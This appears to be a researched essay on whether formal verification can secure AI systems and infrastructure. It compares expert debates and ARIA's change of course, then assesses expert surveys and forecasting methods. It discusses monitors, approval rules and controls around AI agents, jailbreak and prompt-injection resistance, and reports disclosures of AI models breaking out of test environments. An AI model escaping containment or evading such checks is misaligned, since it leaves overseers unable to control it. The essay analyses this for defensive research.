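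Dickson thinks biology is far harder to model than braking. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless might require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers could simulate 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even a perfect formal model needs accurate initial conditions. The truck's verifier needs data on the truck's speed, the state of its brakes and the location of obstacles. To predict how people will react to something an AI system does, a verifier might need data about their brains. Dickson notes that a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would need a million times as much. He also points out that a buyer can't easily confirm that a machine matches the one in the proof, so somebody would have to keep inspecting it.

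Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, that each branch of engineering has formal models based on it, and that researchers are starting to write these in Lean. Another commenter objected that engineers' formal models rely heavily on measurements. Nobody derives the behavior of freezing water from fundamental physics alone, so a complete theory doesn't automatically provide a formal model that a verifier can use.

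The reply about design is stronger, because engineers don't need exact initial conditions if they can establish safe limits for them. For example, they can prove that the truck is safe for every braking rate above 2, which covers wet ground but requires a 25-meter gap. But somebody still has to show that the braking rate will stay above 2, which no proof about the software can do.

Others replied that Dickson had attacked a broader claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. One of their examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Its software could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a human body. Engineers could prove that the software enforces this rule because the rule is about exact strings. The proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or short harmless pieces that a customer later joins.

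Dickson and Omohundro also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, and cited experts who thought it would reach PhD level at proving theorems by 2026. Results such as the Signal proof suggest he was largely right about software. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but expected it to help much less with specifications and formal models of the world. The results so far support Dickson too, since they concern code and protocols, and people still had to review the specifications.

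Omohundro said in the same exchange that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. That is much more achievable than proving that an AI system will never harm anyone.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved in the same direction. Its Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple originally led, set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

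In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing the program's plan. AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient by helping people verify software and other systems as fast as AI can produce them. It moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building open-source tools for formal modeling and proof.

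ARIA cancelled the part of the program that would have trained those models. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said it would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because it expected AI companies to develop many of the same abilities anyway. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*).

The program's first application is now cybersecurity. Ammann cites the HACMS helicopter as evidence that verified components can withstand attack, and wants AI to overcome the great effort that proofs for larger systems require. The program still aims to verify controllers for power grids, transport and medical devices, with a monitor that checks whether the real world matches the formal model's predictions and a backup controller that can take over. In the truck example, such a monitor might detect that the brakes were working worse than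 expected and slow the truck down in time.

Ammann suggests that for scientific models of climate or epidemics, verifiers may have to check for consistency instead of correctness, which concedes part of Dickson's argument. The program also funds tools that help people find mistakes in specifications, and research on how the people affected should decide which risks to accept.

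## What experts have been asked, and what they answered

ARIA turned towards cybersecurity based on its own judgment about where proofs would be most useful. Other organizations have used expert elicitation, which collects specialists' judgments through a set procedure, such as a questionnaire or structured interviews. In an exercise published in July 2026, ratings by 14 AI-security experts placed formal verification ninth on the list of the field's most important priorities, but it was not on the list of the ten most cost-effective. Neither list includes proofs about a model's weights.

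### RAND's question about infrastructure

On June 4, 2026, RAND published *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure*, a survey of experts by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving. According to a Society Speaks discussion page of the same title (2026), the report's question was whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs". Irving has also made forecasts for 2027, which are his own and not a result of the survey.

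An expert's answer to that question depends on which infrastructure they have in mind. They could reasonably say yes about a small gateway that limits outgoing data, but they have more reason to say no about closed accelerator drivers.

Formal methods also include techniques short of full proof, and the summary says only that they can "potentially" show that a system behaves as specified. An expert who favors formal methods for AI infrastructure could therefore be thinking mainly of model checkers or solvers that compare access rules, and could still doubt that anyone will fully verify a hypervisor soon.

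Society Speaks also lists five statements for visitors to vote on. One is that the complexity of AI systems may make formal methods impractical and leave developers complacent. A user posted them the day after RAND published the report, and the page shows no votes on any of them. A reader could easily mistake these statements for the survey's findings.

### Fourteen experts and a list of 60 projects

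For the July agenda, Gekker and colleagues asked more broadly what people who want to improve AI security should work on. Formal verification was one candidate among many, including deterrence policy and background checks.

They produced the rankings in several steps:

1. They invited 30 senior specialists to scoping interviews and held five, with two government officials, one person from industry and two from nonprofits. From their notes they drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects.
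2. They brought 14 experts to a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants suggested more projects, and the researchers merged duplicates.
3. Each participant rated the projects for importance on their own, then discussed the reasons in a small group. The researchers averaged the ratings and left out missing ones.
4. In separate interviews, seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. About 20 had received invitations.
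5. Two researchers searched for existing work on each project from roughly the past five years. They counted only efforts aimed specifically at that project and large enough to make real progress on it, so student projects and demonstrations from hackathons didn't count.

The agenda credits more than 20 experts, but the importance ranking comes from the 14 at the workshop. Eight of them worked on cybersecurity and AI, three on AI policy and national security, and three on both. They are well placed to compare verification with other ways of spending money, but they may know less than formal-methods specialists about how hard a particular proof would be.

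Individual experts then wrote the sections on the 18 chosen areas, drawing on their own research as well as the workshop. The rankings therefore come from the elicitation, while the detailed recommendations are the views of the experts who wrote them. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendation on formal verification could help that company.

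### Ninth for importance

The workshop rated a specific kind of verification, which uses provable mechanisms to prevent an AI system from taking particular dangerous actions, such as sending data out without authorization. These mechanisms are similar to the software that blocks an email assistant from messaging a stranger, and very different from a proof that a model never writes anything harmful.

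Proofs could also help with several other areas in the top ten. The table below ranks the areas by the experts' ratings. The last column, which the experts didn't rate, is based on what engineers have already proved elsewhere.

| Rank | Area | What a proof could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | Nothing |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Nothing |
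| 3 | Permissions for AI agents | The software refuses every action that the rules forbid |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Keys go only to approved software |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Generated code meets its specification |
| 6 | Partnerships between government and AI companies | Nothing |
| 7 | Audits of AI companies and systems | An auditor can rerun a proof instead of trusting the company |
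| 8 | A tamper-proof module for model weights | The module's circuits enforce its rules |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | The area itself |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Little, because it mostly concerns human decisions |

Ninth place may therefore understate how useful the experts would find proofs. Someone who rated permissions for AI agents highly may want software that provably enforces them, but their rating counted towards permissions, which came third. Or they may have been thinking of ordinary, well-tested software. The ratings measure support for goals, several of which can be met without proofs.

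### Why the cost-effective list leaves verification out

Gekker and colleagues calculated cost-effectiveness from an area's importance, the effort it would take, and how much work on it already exists. Effort here means organizational complexity, coordination and technical difficulty as well as money. The top ten were:

1. a shared hub of AI-security resources
2. specifications for the most demanding red-teaming
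3. plans for responding to incidents
4. risk management for AI agents
5. studies of how AI agents might attack the systems they run on
6. sharing information about threats and incidents
7. security standards
8. studies of how AI could affect society
9. a standard set of terms
10. government background checks for staff with sensitive access

Most of these require people to write documents or set up institutions, and none mainly requires inventing new security technology. Eight of the ten most important areas are missing here, including confidential computing, secure code generation, the tamper-proof module and formal verification, so verification wasn't singled out.

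A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose experts rate a proof project 4.5 out of 5 for importance and 5 for effort, and rate a standard set of terms 3 for importance and 1 for effort. Dividing importance by effort gives 0.9 for the proof and 3 for the terms. The terms score higher, but they would not stop an attacker from stealing the weights. Someone with a small budget might sensibly start with the terms, but a government that needs a secure data center still has to pay for the proof project.

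An area can also score badly because many people already work on it, but the pattern across the two lists suggests that effort is the likelier reason for verification's result. The effort required was also changing fast when experts estimated it. The agenda came out four months before Google DeepMind announced its proof about Signal's encryption. An expert thinking of seL4's proof would give a much higher effort score than one who had just seen AI agents verify a cryptographic library.

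Red-teaming's high ranking matters for verification too, because attackers can test the assumptions on which a proof depends. The agenda recommends giving testers insider credentials, full knowledge of the system and physical access to the building when they simulate the most capable states. DARPA's Red Team, by contrast, had no physical access to the HACMS vehicles. According to the agenda, no commercial service can yet fully simulate attackers at that level, so a data center could have sound proofs and pass its tests without being tested against the attackers it was built to resist.

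### Controls outside the model

The agenda's chapter on AI agents treats formal verification as one of four approaches that work together. Permissions limit what an agent can attempt, and verification guarantees selected security properties by design. Risk management governs how much autonomy an agent gets over time, while threat modeling identifies what needs defending. The chapter focuses on the system around the model because it attributes many of the most serious risks to the tools, data and authority that people give an agent.

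Part of its case is that companies designed their access systems for employees with stable roles and fairly predictable habits. If an agent makes hundreds of requests a day, the person approving them will get tired and start clicking "yes". A company could use another AI agent as the reviewer, but the two agents may share blind spots, and one malicious input may fool both.

If two human reviewers each miss one bad request in 20 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 400. If a company replaces them with two copies of a model with the same error rate, and the copies miss the same requests, both will miss one in 20, and adding more copies won't help. A rule in conventional code can catch what the copies miss, and a proof can establish that the code applies the rule to every request. The rule may still be wrong, so engineers would need to check it without relying on the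 same model.

The agenda also suggests letting agents act before anyone has approved the action, then reversing the action if a reviewer refuses. This would keep long tasks moving, but it works only for actions that software can undo. An agent can restore an old version of a document, but it can't recall an email that someone has already read. Engineers could write the necessary rule as

∀ *a* : done(*a*) ∧ ¬reversible(*a*) → approvedBefore(*a*)

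The rule is that the system carries out an irreversible action only if someone approved it beforehand. Proving that the software follows this rule looks feasible, since the software only has to check a label and an approval before it acts. But someone still has to label each action correctly, which can be hard. Deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists. Publishing a secret may be irreversible even if the page is taken down a minute later. The agenda lists deciding which actions are reversible, and limiting how hard they are to undo, among the design problems.

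### The tamper-proof weight module

The eighth-ranked area shows more specifically what verified AI infrastructure might include. The proposal would seal an AI accelerator inside a tamper-resistant module that can run a trained model but has no general-purpose commands for copying its weights. The weights would be stored in one part of the chip's memory, which the hardware would allow to be written only once. Another part would hold inputs, intermediate values and answers, and fixed pathways between the two would prevent the weights from leaking across. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations. The proposal calls for engineers to design the module from the start so that its critical security properties can be formally verified, much as seL4's designers did with their kernel.

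A restricted chip of this kind should be easier to specify than an ordinary accelerator because it does fewer things. But its outputs would still reveal some information about the weights.

The closest existing devices are hardware security modules, which banks and other organizations use to hold cryptographic keys. Such a module can sign a document without revealing the key, and according to the agenda, decades of cryptographic research have made its operations provably safe. Nobody has done the equivalent work for running AI models. Researchers would first have to find an interface that leaks acceptably little information with each answer, perhaps by adding noise or by withholding the model's intermediate reasoning and most of its word probabilities. Even then, customers could copy some of the model's abilities through distillation.

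The physical assumptions are demanding too. The agenda cites estimates that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and puts the complete module several years away. It suggests security should slow the model by less than about 10 per cent. The workshop's rating therefore reflects how valuable such a module would be, and doesn't mean anyone is ready to build one.

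None of the 18 areas is about training models to resist jailbreaks or proving anything about their weights. The closest suggestion is a project to measure how well systems resist prompt injection. The agenda calls early research on inputs that fool classifiers foundational, but says that research assumed a model was a narrow part of a larger system. The rankings support work on controls around a model. Because the areas don't include proofs about the model itself, the rankings don't show how the same experts would rate such proofs.

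### What $10 million could buy

In 2025, researchers surveyed 53 experts from academia, industry and civil society on 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security. Each expert rated some of the areas from 1 to 5 for importance (how likely work in the area was to significantly reduce harm from AI) and tractability (whether $10 million could produce significant progress).

The workshop participants in the July agenda rated importance for AI security, whereas the 2025 experts had to consider harm. The difference matters for verification because a proof that protects a model's weights clearly improves security, but how much harm it prevents depends on who would have stolen the weights and what they would have done with them. An expert who expects most harm to come from a model's authorized users could rate the same proof high for security and low for reducing harm.

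Naming a sum of money makes the tractability question more precise, but the answer still depends on the cost of proofs. At seL4's estimated $350 per line, $10 million pays for about 29,000 lines of verified code, roughly three times the size of that kernel. AI agents recently verified cryptographic code for about a hundredth of that price, at which $10 million pays for about 2.9 million lines. The larger figure is optimistic for most software, which is harder to specify than cryptography. Still, experts who disagree only about how AI affects proof costs could give very different ratings.

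The amount of money hardly matters for proving that a language model is never harmful until someone can define "harmful". An extra $10 million might still pay for useful research on specifications or small networks, which a generous expert might call significant progress. Experts would therefore find it almost impossible to give a single rating to an item called "formal verification" that covered both a gateway and a chatbot. An expert might give it a 3 because both are moderately promising, or because one is a 5 and the other a 1.

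### The formal-methods community in 2020

The largest group of formal-methods specialists was surveyed before AI systems could write proofs of production code. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) put 30 questions to 130 experts, including three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The survey marked the 25th anniversary of FMICS, a conference on formal methods for industrial systems. Its questions covered the past, present and future of formal methods in research, industry and education, and the publication includes 111 position statements by participants.

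The group's knowledge helps explain why engineers did or didn't adopt these methods, but it is less useful as a guide to what proofs can do for AI security now. When these experts considered the future of formal methods, they had no projects like CryptoProver or AlphaProof Code to judge by. Garavel and colleagues also describe the result partly as a "family picture" of the field's key figures. These people had built their careers on formal methods, so their answers can't show how security managers or AI developers would rank verification against other spending.

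A current survey of formal-methods specialists can account for the change in technology. It still needs to be paired with something like the July workshop, because specialists who can judge whether a proof is feasible may not know whether an AI company has more urgent problems.

### Expert statements without a vote

Experts also influence the debate through joint statements, workshops and papers based on private conversations. These can contain good arguments, but they don't measure opinion the way ratings given separately by each expert do.

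The Singapore Consensus, which distinguishes verification from validation, is a joint statement, so readers can't tell from it how strongly each signatory supports a particular priority. Someone who thinks verification is the most promising idea in AI safety and someone who thinks it merits one small project could both accept a sentence that recommends research on it.

RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (August 2026) examines the ordinary software that essential services depend on. It draws on a literature review and conversations with more than two dozen experts, some of them in high-assurance software engineering. RAND used a language model to help with research and drafting. The conclusions are the authors' own.

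They propose a series of technical meetings in cycles of four to six weeks. Participants would examine what AI can currently do in analyzing code and review the findings of programs such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. They would then write concrete guidance for infrastructure operators who want to start assessing their software with AI. The proposal is meant to help find weaknesses quickly, and operators could act on it without first writing a formal specification. The short cycles also suit the subject, because estimates of the work involved may be wrong within a month. If the assessments turn up a small component that many operators share, that component could then be formally verified.

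The same month, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, held a workshop on proofs and AI. According to its *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026), the aim was to advance the use of formal methods in securing AI-enabled national-security systems and critical infrastructure. Participants were to identify challenges and successes and draw up plans with a clear owner for each action. Because the workshop was meant to promote formal methods, it isn't a test of whether experts in general think they deserve wider use.

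The laboratory argues in its background note that modern AI is nondeterministic, while formal methods are deterministic and could provide guaranteed boundaries. The claim about boundaries fits the evidence from information-flow tracking and verified gateways, but nondeterminism is not the main difficulty. An operator can make a model deterministic by having it always choose the most likely next word and fixing the order in which it adds numbers, but a successful jailbreak prompt will then produce the same harmful answer every time.

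The table shows whom each group of researchers consulted and what resulted. Of the sources listed, only the July agenda ranks verification against named alternatives, and that ranking concerns controls around models.

| Source | Who took part | Method | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's June 2026 survey, as summarized by Society Speaks | Experts on formal methods | Survey | Whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure AI runs on | An assessment focused on infrastructure |
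| Gekker and colleagues | 14 people who rated importance, seven who rated effort | Workshop, interviews and a search for existing work | Priorities for AI security | Verified limits on AI actions ninth for importance and outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness; no area devoted to proofs about weights |
| The 2025 survey of research priorities | 53 experts from academia, industry and civil society | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 105 areas of AI reliability and security | Scores for importance and for progress possible with $10 million |
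| Garavel and colleagues | 130 formal-methods experts | 30 questions | Formal methods in research, industry and education | Answers and 111 position statements about the field as a whole |
| The Singapore Consensus | Its authors | Jointly written statement | Research priorities in AI safety | Separates meeting a specification from having the right one |
| RAND on critical infrastructure | More than two dozen experts | Literature review and discussions | Ordinary software under threat from AI-assisted attackers | A plan for rapid meetings on AI-assisted code analysis |
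| Idaho National Laboratory | Workshop participants | Group discussion | Formal methods for AI in national security and infrastructure | A premise that proofs could set firm boundaries around AI systems |

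## How far the expert surveys can be trusted

A small survey can show which arguments specialists find persuasive and where they disagree. Its percentages are less reliable because they depend heavily on who answered and on how and when the organizers asked.

### Fifteen out of 23

In a hypothetical survey, 15 of 23 experts, or 65 per cent, say formal verification would help. Even if the organizers drew the 23 at random from all relevant experts, another draw would probably give a different share. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true share in about 95 of every 100 such surveys.

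The Wilson interval is a version that works well for small samples. It includes every true share *p* for which

|15/23 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/23)

The square root is the typical gap between the true share and the share in a random sample of 23. About 95 per cent of samples fall within 1.96 times that gap. Solving for *p* gives a range from about 45 to 81 per cent, so the result is consistent with anything from a slight majority against verification to a large majority for it. Halving the width of the range would take roughly four times as many respondents.

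An area's average rating may come from far fewer people than took the survey. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which covered research priorities, each of the 53 experts rated only some areas. The top-ranked area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, averaged 5 for importance from three people and 4.25 for tractability from four. Multiplying these averages gave it a score of 21.25. A fourth importance rating of 3 would have lowered that average to 4.5 and the score to about 19.1, moving the area from first place to joint fourth. The researchers describe the results as directional.

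### Who answers

The Wilson interval is too narrow for most expert surveys because it assumes a random sample. Organizers usually invite people they know of, and those people decide whether to reply. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and about one in ten took part. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and warn that some, who volunteered through a public form, may worry about AI more than other experts do.

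If supporters of verification in the invented survey were twice as likely to reply as doubters, each supporter should count as half a person. That leaves 7.5 supporters against eight doubters, so true support is 48 per cent. More replies with the same bias wouldn't correct the estimate. With 1,500 supporters among 2,300 respondents, the interval would run from about 63 to 67 per cent and exclude the true figure.

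Recruiting from one profession creates a similar problem. Formal-methods specialists have a stake in the field and may know less about how attackers get in, while security practitioners may not know how much work a proof takes. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 national-security practitioners, most of whom had worked for the US government, for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). The respondents named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats, and saw the main gaps as institutional rather than technical. People with that experience can judge whether a proof would address the attacks they see.

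O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in each research area and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew. This makes the ratings better informed, but it also means asking people whether their own field deserves another $10 million. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders, but the signal is weaker because respondents chose which areas to rate.

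The mix of professions on a panel can determine whether a majority says yes. Suppose 80 per cent of formal-methods specialists and 30 per cent of security practitioners would say yes to a question. A panel with 20 specialists and ten practitioners would report 63 per cent support, while a panel with ten specialists and 20 practitioners would report 47 per cent.

A balanced panel on AI infrastructure might include ten people who have verified working software, ten who attack systems or investigate break-ins, and ten who run AI data centers or design their chips. The organizers should publish each group's answers separately, along with how many people declined and any financial interests.

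Surveys should also ask each group of experts about the part of the problem it knows. A verification specialist might estimate that a proof would stop 90 per cent of attacks on a gateway's code. An attacker might estimate that only 10 per cent of attempts to steal a model's weights would target that code. Together, these estimates imply that the proof would stop about 9 per cent of attempts, which neither group could have worked out alone.

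### One question with several meanings

Someone thinking of operating-system kernels will probably answer yes to "Can formal verification reduce AI cybersecurity risk?", while someone thinking of jailbreaks will probably answer no, even if they agree on every fact. The wording also makes it too easy to answer yes, because "can" requires only that a reduction is possible and "reduce" covers even a tiny one.

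"Verification" has another meaning in AI policy. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use it to mean checking that countries follow agreed rules about AI, with methods such as power sensors and whistleblower programs. An arms-control expert could therefore strongly support verification for AI without having mathematical proofs in mind.

Many respondents will say that a question is too broad if the questionnaire lets them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether operators could detect an AI agent exceeding its limits, intervene and restore safe behavior. Forty-eight per cent answered that "it depends entirely on implementation". If the only options had been yes and no, the results would have shown a disagreement that might not exist.

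The form of a question can also change a ranking. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the severity of 24 risks and, separately, to choose the three that most concerned them. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the top concerns. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks they knew about but could choose any three risks for the other question.

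The broad question about formal verification could be replaced with three that have definite answers:

1. Of the vulnerabilities that CISA adds in 2028 to its list of flaws attackers have exploited, what percentage would a proof of memory safety have ruled out?
2. How likely is it that, by the end of 2028, at least one of five named AI companies will keep its weights behind a gateway with a published, machine-checked proof that it limits outgoing data?
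3. How likely is it that, by the end of 2028, researchers will publish a machine-checked proof that a language model with at least a billion parameters never gives a harmful answer to any prompt, without help from a separate filter?

The third question needs two more conditions. A named panel has to accept the proof's definition of "harmful", and the model has to answer at least 95 per cent of a fixed set of harmless requests. Otherwise a proof could count as a success even if its definition were useless or the model refused everything. If the questions are separated, the person thinking of kernels and the person thinking of jailbreaks could give the same three answers.

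### Importance and split opinions

An expert who expects work in a research area to fail can still rate its importance as high as 5, because the survey question assumes success. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether solving an area's main problems and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses.

Their tractability question came closer to a forecast because it was about measurable advances within two years. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including access control and confidential computing, where proofs could help. The researchers concluded that such areas probably need larger, multiyear programs. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about tractability, so their ranking of the dangers that worry experts doesn't show which defenses would work.

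A median can hide a split between experts. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33 per cent. But the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent, and answers clustered at both extremes.

In a split panel, one person can move the median a long way. Suppose 11 experts put the chance of a successful proof at 10 per cent and ten put it at 80 per cent. The median is 10 per cent. If one expert switches from 10 to 80, the median rises to 80, but the mean rises only from 43 to 47. Organizers should therefore publish the full spread of answers and the main reasons on each side. For example, it would be more useful to know that one group expects AI to write the specifications and the other doesn't than to know the median or the mean.

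Whether a survey finds "consensus" depends on how the term is defined. Saeri and colleagues required at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to match it exactly. Ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met this standard 81 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for "moderately vulnerable". The definition probably explains part of this gap, because a median at the top of a five-point scale requires about half the panel to have chosen that exact answer, while a median in the middle requires no such agreement.

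### Answers that go out of date

Estimates of what is feasible go out of date quickly when the technology is improving. O'Brien and colleagues collected the experts' answers between December 2024 and March 2025, before AI made it much easier to produce proofs of cryptographic code.

A survey's publication date can make its answers look newer than they are. Saeri and colleagues published their survey in June 2026, but the experts answered it between September and November 2025. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues stopped collecting answers on July 15, 2026, shortly before several disclosures that AI models had broken out of their test environments. The respondents might now be less confident that operators can contain an AI agent.

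An older survey's estimates of how much effort a proof takes are less reliable than its arguments about what a proof would leave uncovered, because the estimates go out of date sooner. Even when proofs become easier to produce, someone still has to define "harmful," and an employee can still give away a password.

### The record of AI forecasts

Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on three benchmarks of mathematics,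 general knowledge and reading.

An event with an 8.6 per cent chance sometimes happens, so one surprise doesn't prove a forecast was bad. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias. They aren't fully independent, though, because the same advances in language models affected all four.

More recent forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the post that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was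 still far too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, with the survey still open, the research group METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had therefore happened with more than seven months left.

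The panel's broader opinions changed more slowly. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will affect society by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months.

This record is a reason to expect AI to write difficult proofs sooner than experts estimate, because a proof checker marks a proof as right or wrong, much as a benchmark marks an answer. It is a weaker reason to expect companies to adopt verified systems sooner. In the 2022 tournament, the same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, the median domain expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured about 0.01 million. Replacing chips and data-center software may be more like building those machines than improving a benchmark score, though a few climate questions are too little evidence to be sure.

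### Which survey designs improve accuracy

Combining forecasts has some of the clearest support. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation of individual accuracy. Taking the median lets high and low errors cancel, but it can't correct an error most people share, such as underestimating AI.

Individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Even the combined forecast didn't beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes, which suit such rules. Still, a survey about AI-written proofs should publish a trend, such as the change in cost per verified line, beside the experts' forecasts. Readers could then see whether experts expected the trend to continue and ask why if they didn't.

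The Delphi method asks the same people for estimates in several rounds. Saeri and colleagues used three:

1. Experts gave ratings and could explain their reasons.
2. The researchers showed them charts of everyone's ratings with the reasons, without names, and let them revise their own.
3. The experts saw the second-round results and could revise again.

In a survey about verification, experts' written reasons would make it clear if one person meant kernels and another meant jailbreaks. Anonymity also makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But people may move towards the majority view because it is the majority view. Of the 272 experts, 58 didn't complete all three rounds. The researchers filled in people's earlier answers in later rounds, which saves time but makes it easy to leave an answer unchanged.

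Agreement after three Delphi rounds isn't evidence of accuracy. Saeri and colleagues asked about harm up to 2030, so nobody can check those estimates yet. They say Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" some disagreements, especially about risks with no historical record.

Other methods are meant to reduce overconfidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a variant of Delphi called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and states how confident they are that the range contains the true value. If experts claim 90 per cent confidence but only half their ranges contain the true value, their future ranges should be wider.

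Organizers can check this sooner with calibration questions, whose answers they already know or will soon learn. For example, they might ask how many problems the winner of the next neural-network verification competition will solve. They can then give more weight to experts who do well, a method that Roger Cooke formalized in 1991. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes performance weighting and related techniques as standard in high-stakes fields, but wide use doesn't prove that they would improve forecasts about AI security.

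Experts and superforecasters in the tournament had almost the same short-term accuracy, so there was little basis for giving either group more weight. Participants' short-term accuracy also had almost no relationship to their views on risks by 2100. Calibration questions about next year's proofs may therefore help identify who will forecast proofs well in 2028, but they can't identify who is right about AI in the distant future.

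Conditional forecasts can separate disagreements about verification from disagreements about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 under different assumptions about AI's abilities and the safeguards in place. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* similarly used stated scenarios for AI progress. A survey on verification could ask how likely a full proof of a hypervisor is by 2028 if proofs cost $100 a line, and if they cost $1. Two experts who disagree about which price is more realistic might still give the same pair of answers.

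Dated forecasts also let readers score the experts later. The Brier score squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. Geoffrey Irving's forecasts for the end of 2027 can be scored this way because they specify achievements and a deadline, but there are only three. Even if they were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of coming true, at least one would fail about half the time, so readers could infer little about his judgment from a single miss. Organizers would learn more by asking 30 people the same 20 dated questions and publishing everyone's scores.
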